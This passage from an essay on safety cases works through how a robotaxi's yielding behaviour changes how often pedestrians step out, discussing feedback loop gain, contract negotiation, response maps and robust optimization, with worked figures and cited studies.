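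When people step out in 41.7 of every 1,000 encounters, the car yields in about 92% of encounters. To keep the promise of 1 collision per million encounters, it must hit someone in no more than 2.4 of every 100,000 step-outs, compared with 10 for the original car. If the engineers can't achieve that rate, the company would do better to keep the original design, which faces 29 step-outs per 1,000 encounters, and promise 2.9 collisions per million.

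Solving the loop has helped the company surprisingly little, because most of the improvement over a car built for 1,000 step-outs came from knowing that there would never be more than 45. Even a car that always yields faces only that many, and would need a collision chance of at most 2.2 per 100,000.

In another city, pedestrians may respond more strongly, with r = 5 + 120y. The number of step-outs is then

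r = 65 + 1.2a

until the car yields every time. The loop gain is 1.2, so whenever the company raises its assumption, step-outs rise by more than it has allowed for. Starting from 10, it would find 77 step-outs and then 125, by which time the car yields in every encounter. No assumption below this worst case is true in use. The collision chance per step-out would have to fall to 0.8 per 100,000. With the original brakes, there would be 12.5 collisions per million, although human drivers in this city would cause 20.

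A loop gain below 1 doesn't always help either. With r = 5 + 60y, the gain is 0.6 and the calculated limit is 87.5, but even a car that always yielded would face only 65. The company again has to plan for the worst case of 65. In this example, it can do better only if the slope, here 60, is below 45.

In *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023) note that when a condition of this kind fails, it is unclear how to change the contracts. In their method, neighbouring components negotiate until their contracts fit. They prove that negotiation ends and finds a solution if one exists, but only under technical conditions and for networks that have no loops or consist of identical components.

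*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022) presents a method that measures how far a set of contracts is from fitting together and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch. In the robotaxi example, the first design assumed 10 step-outs and met 29, so by a simple measure its mismatch is 19. The second design's mismatch is 7.6. The method relies on every component calculating how a change in its contract would affect it, which a crowd of pedestrians can't do.

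Institutions can negotiate, however. For example, a hospital could agree in writing to keep its night shift as a condition of installing an alarm. The assumption that a nurse will answer the alarm would then depend on that commitment, which the hospital might still break to save money.

### Keeping the system's influence small

The company can also weaken the loop. Suppose it gets more of the extra safety from better brakes and lower speeds, so that a car built for *a* step-outs has to yield in only 0.55 + 0.005*a* of encounters. The loop gain then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the assumption holds from 33.8 step-outs upwards instead of from 41.7. Alternatively, the company could have its cars yield generously only at marked crossings, so people gain less by stepping out elsewhere. Either change could make journeys slower or the cars more expensive.

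Another option is to limit the number of robotaxis. This protects the assumption only while few people have learned how the cars behave, or if people can't tell robotaxis from other cars and respond to how often traffic yields on average. Pedestrians who recognise a robotaxi and know how it behaves will step out in front of it just as often when there are ten as when there are ten thousand.

The table shows this last case for the original robotaxi, which yields in 60% of encounters, and human drivers who yield in 12.5%.

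| Robotaxis' share of encounters | Step-outs per 1,000 | Collisions per million, robotaxis | Collisions per million, human drivers | Collisions per million, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 15.7 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 11.5 |
| 60% | 21.4 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 29 | 2.9 | – | 2.9 |

When robotaxis account for 5% of encounters, the company's promise is nearly true. But the street is more dangerous overall, because pedestrians also step out more in front of human drivers, who are worse at avoiding them. Total collisions stay above the original level until robotaxis account for about 58% of encounters. A regulator who looked only at the robotaxis' record would approve of the limit, although the city would be safer with no robotaxis or with many more.

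A slow rollout gives the company time to notice how people respond. If habits move a tenth of the way towards their final level each month, as in the earlier example with memory, an assumption of 15 step-outs would be true for two months and false in the third. A slow rollout doesn't change the final level, so it helps only if the company measures the step-out rate and is prepared to stop.

### Measuring the response

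All these calculations depend on how much people's behaviour changes for a given change in driving style. Researchers can't estimate this from the road recordings, which mostly show people's reactions to one style at a time, but they can vary the style in a simulator.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 50 New York drivers who wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through a simulated junction with yield signs. The drivers met three kinds of automated car. One always yielded, one never did, and a "contingent" car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to yield.

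A response map is a formula that predicts what a driver does from the recent movements of both cars. Broaddus and colleagues predicted how hard a driver would accelerate or brake from three seconds of both cars' positions, allowing half a second for the driver to react. They assumed the relationship was linear and fitted a separate map for each type of car and each traffic situation, which gave 31 maps with enough data.

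The maps differed between the cars. In one situation where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the yielding and contingent cars crossed in front of them, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to soon be out of the way. According to the published trial counts, human drivers went first in 76% of trials with the yielding car, 58% with the contingent car and 5% with the car that never yielded. These shares partly reflect how the researchers programmed the cars, since a car that waits lets the human go first even if the human is no bolder than usual.

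Broaddus and colleagues consider the fit good because every map had a mean squared error below 1, when the largest possible value was 4. This is a weak test because they measured pedal use on a scale from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted no pedal use would never have an error above 1. Most of the maps had errors well below 1, but the comparison with 4 makes them look more accurate than they are.

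The maps describe how drivers react over a few seconds, but the robotaxi company needs to know how their habits change over months. A driver who has met a yielding car a thousand times may follow a different map from one who has met it twice. Broaddus and colleagues leave the analysis of safety and stability to future work. They also mention, but do not fit, a version in which the map gives a set of possible actions instead of a single action. A safety guarantee would need a version like this because the guarantee has to cover drivers who differ from the average.

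### Planning for a range of responses

If the company can't measure the slope exactly, it can plan for a range. Suppose it knows only that the slope lies between 30 and 50. With human drivers, who yield in 12.5% of encounters, these slopes imply 8.75 and 11.25 step-outs per 1,000. A street count before deployment could easily fail to distinguish the two rates. To be safe across the range, the company has to assume 55 step-outs per 1,000 instead of 41.7, so it must keep collisions to at most 1.8 per 100,000 step-outs.

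Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply the same idea to prediction models that change their own data. Their method considers all distributions within a certain distance of the data that a model's deployment produces, and minimises the loss on the worst of them. They prove that repeated retraining settles if

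ωε < γ/β.

This is the condition for ordinary retraining with one more factor, ω, which limits how far the worst distribution moves for each unit that the actual data move. Planning for a range of responses therefore still requires a small loop gain. In the paper's simulations with credit records, both methods settled when people responded weakly, but neither did when people responded very strongly.

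In a test on artificial data with a majority group of 80% and a minority of 20%, this caution reduced overall accuracy from 84% to 70%. The ordinary model was right for about 90% of the majority and 54% of the minority, while the robust model was right for about 71% and 66%. The robust method may still be the better choice for safety, where a few people who behave differently can cause most of the accidents. But it protects only against responses near the ones the company has observed, and a very different new habit may fall outside that range.

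### When people respond to the new contract

Even a contract that includes people's response to the system may change that response. Suppose the robotaxi company announces that it has redesigned its cars for a city where people step out more often. Some pedestrians may take this as permission to step out. The company measured its response function before the announcement, so the function is out of date. If the company corrects it and announces the new one, people can respond to that too, so on this view the function is always out of date.

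The steps can get smaller, though. Suppose each step-out per 1,000 above the original 10 in the announced figure encourages another 0.2 step-outs. The loop gain rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the assumption now has to be about 54 instead of 41.7 to be true in use. At that value the car yields in every encounter, and the published figure already includes the step-outs it encourages. This applies the 1954 argument about election forecasts to a safety case.

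But that answer requires the company to know how people respond to announcements. Someone can always suggest a response the calculation left out, such as pedestrians who have read the safety case campaigning for slower traffic. Nobody can show that a list of responses is complete, so the company needs a claim that doesn't depend on having listed them all.

The company could use a bound that covers every response, including responses to the bound itself. For example, people don't usually step out unless they want to cross. If the pedestrian wants to cross in 200 of every 1,000 encounters, step-outs can't exceed 200, whatever people have read about the cars. To keep its promise under this bound, the company would need a collision chance of 0.5 per 100,000, one-twentieth of the original car's. The bound is still uncertain, because people who find crossing easier may decide to cross more often.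 Only a physical limit would hold however people respond, and physical limits are usually much looser.

Alternatively, the company can limit the claim to a certain period and fleet size. Suppose it has good evidence that habits can add at most 2 step-outs per 1,000 in any month, beyond what the response function predicts. A one-month claim then has to assume 45 step-outs per 1,000, a three-month claim 51, and a one-year claim 69. At the end of each period, the company counts again and issues a new claim. The limit on fleet size matters because a much larger fleet could make habits change faster.

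This is a substantial concession to the objection, because the company no longer has a proof it can complete before deployment and rely on indefinitely. It has to keep measuring, and somebody must have the power to stop the cars if the count is too high. If habits keep drifting in the same direction, each new claim starts from a higher figure, and eventually the company will have to improve the car, weaken its promise or withdraw. The limit of 2 per month is itself an assumption about people, but the company can test it every month, unlike an assumption about the distant future.

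A claim that lasts a month is also of little use to a city deciding whether to close an emergency ward, since reopening one would take years. The short term may be an advantage, because a city that knows the figure is valid only until the next count has less reason to depend on it, unless the company has renewed the claim so often that everyone expects it to continue.
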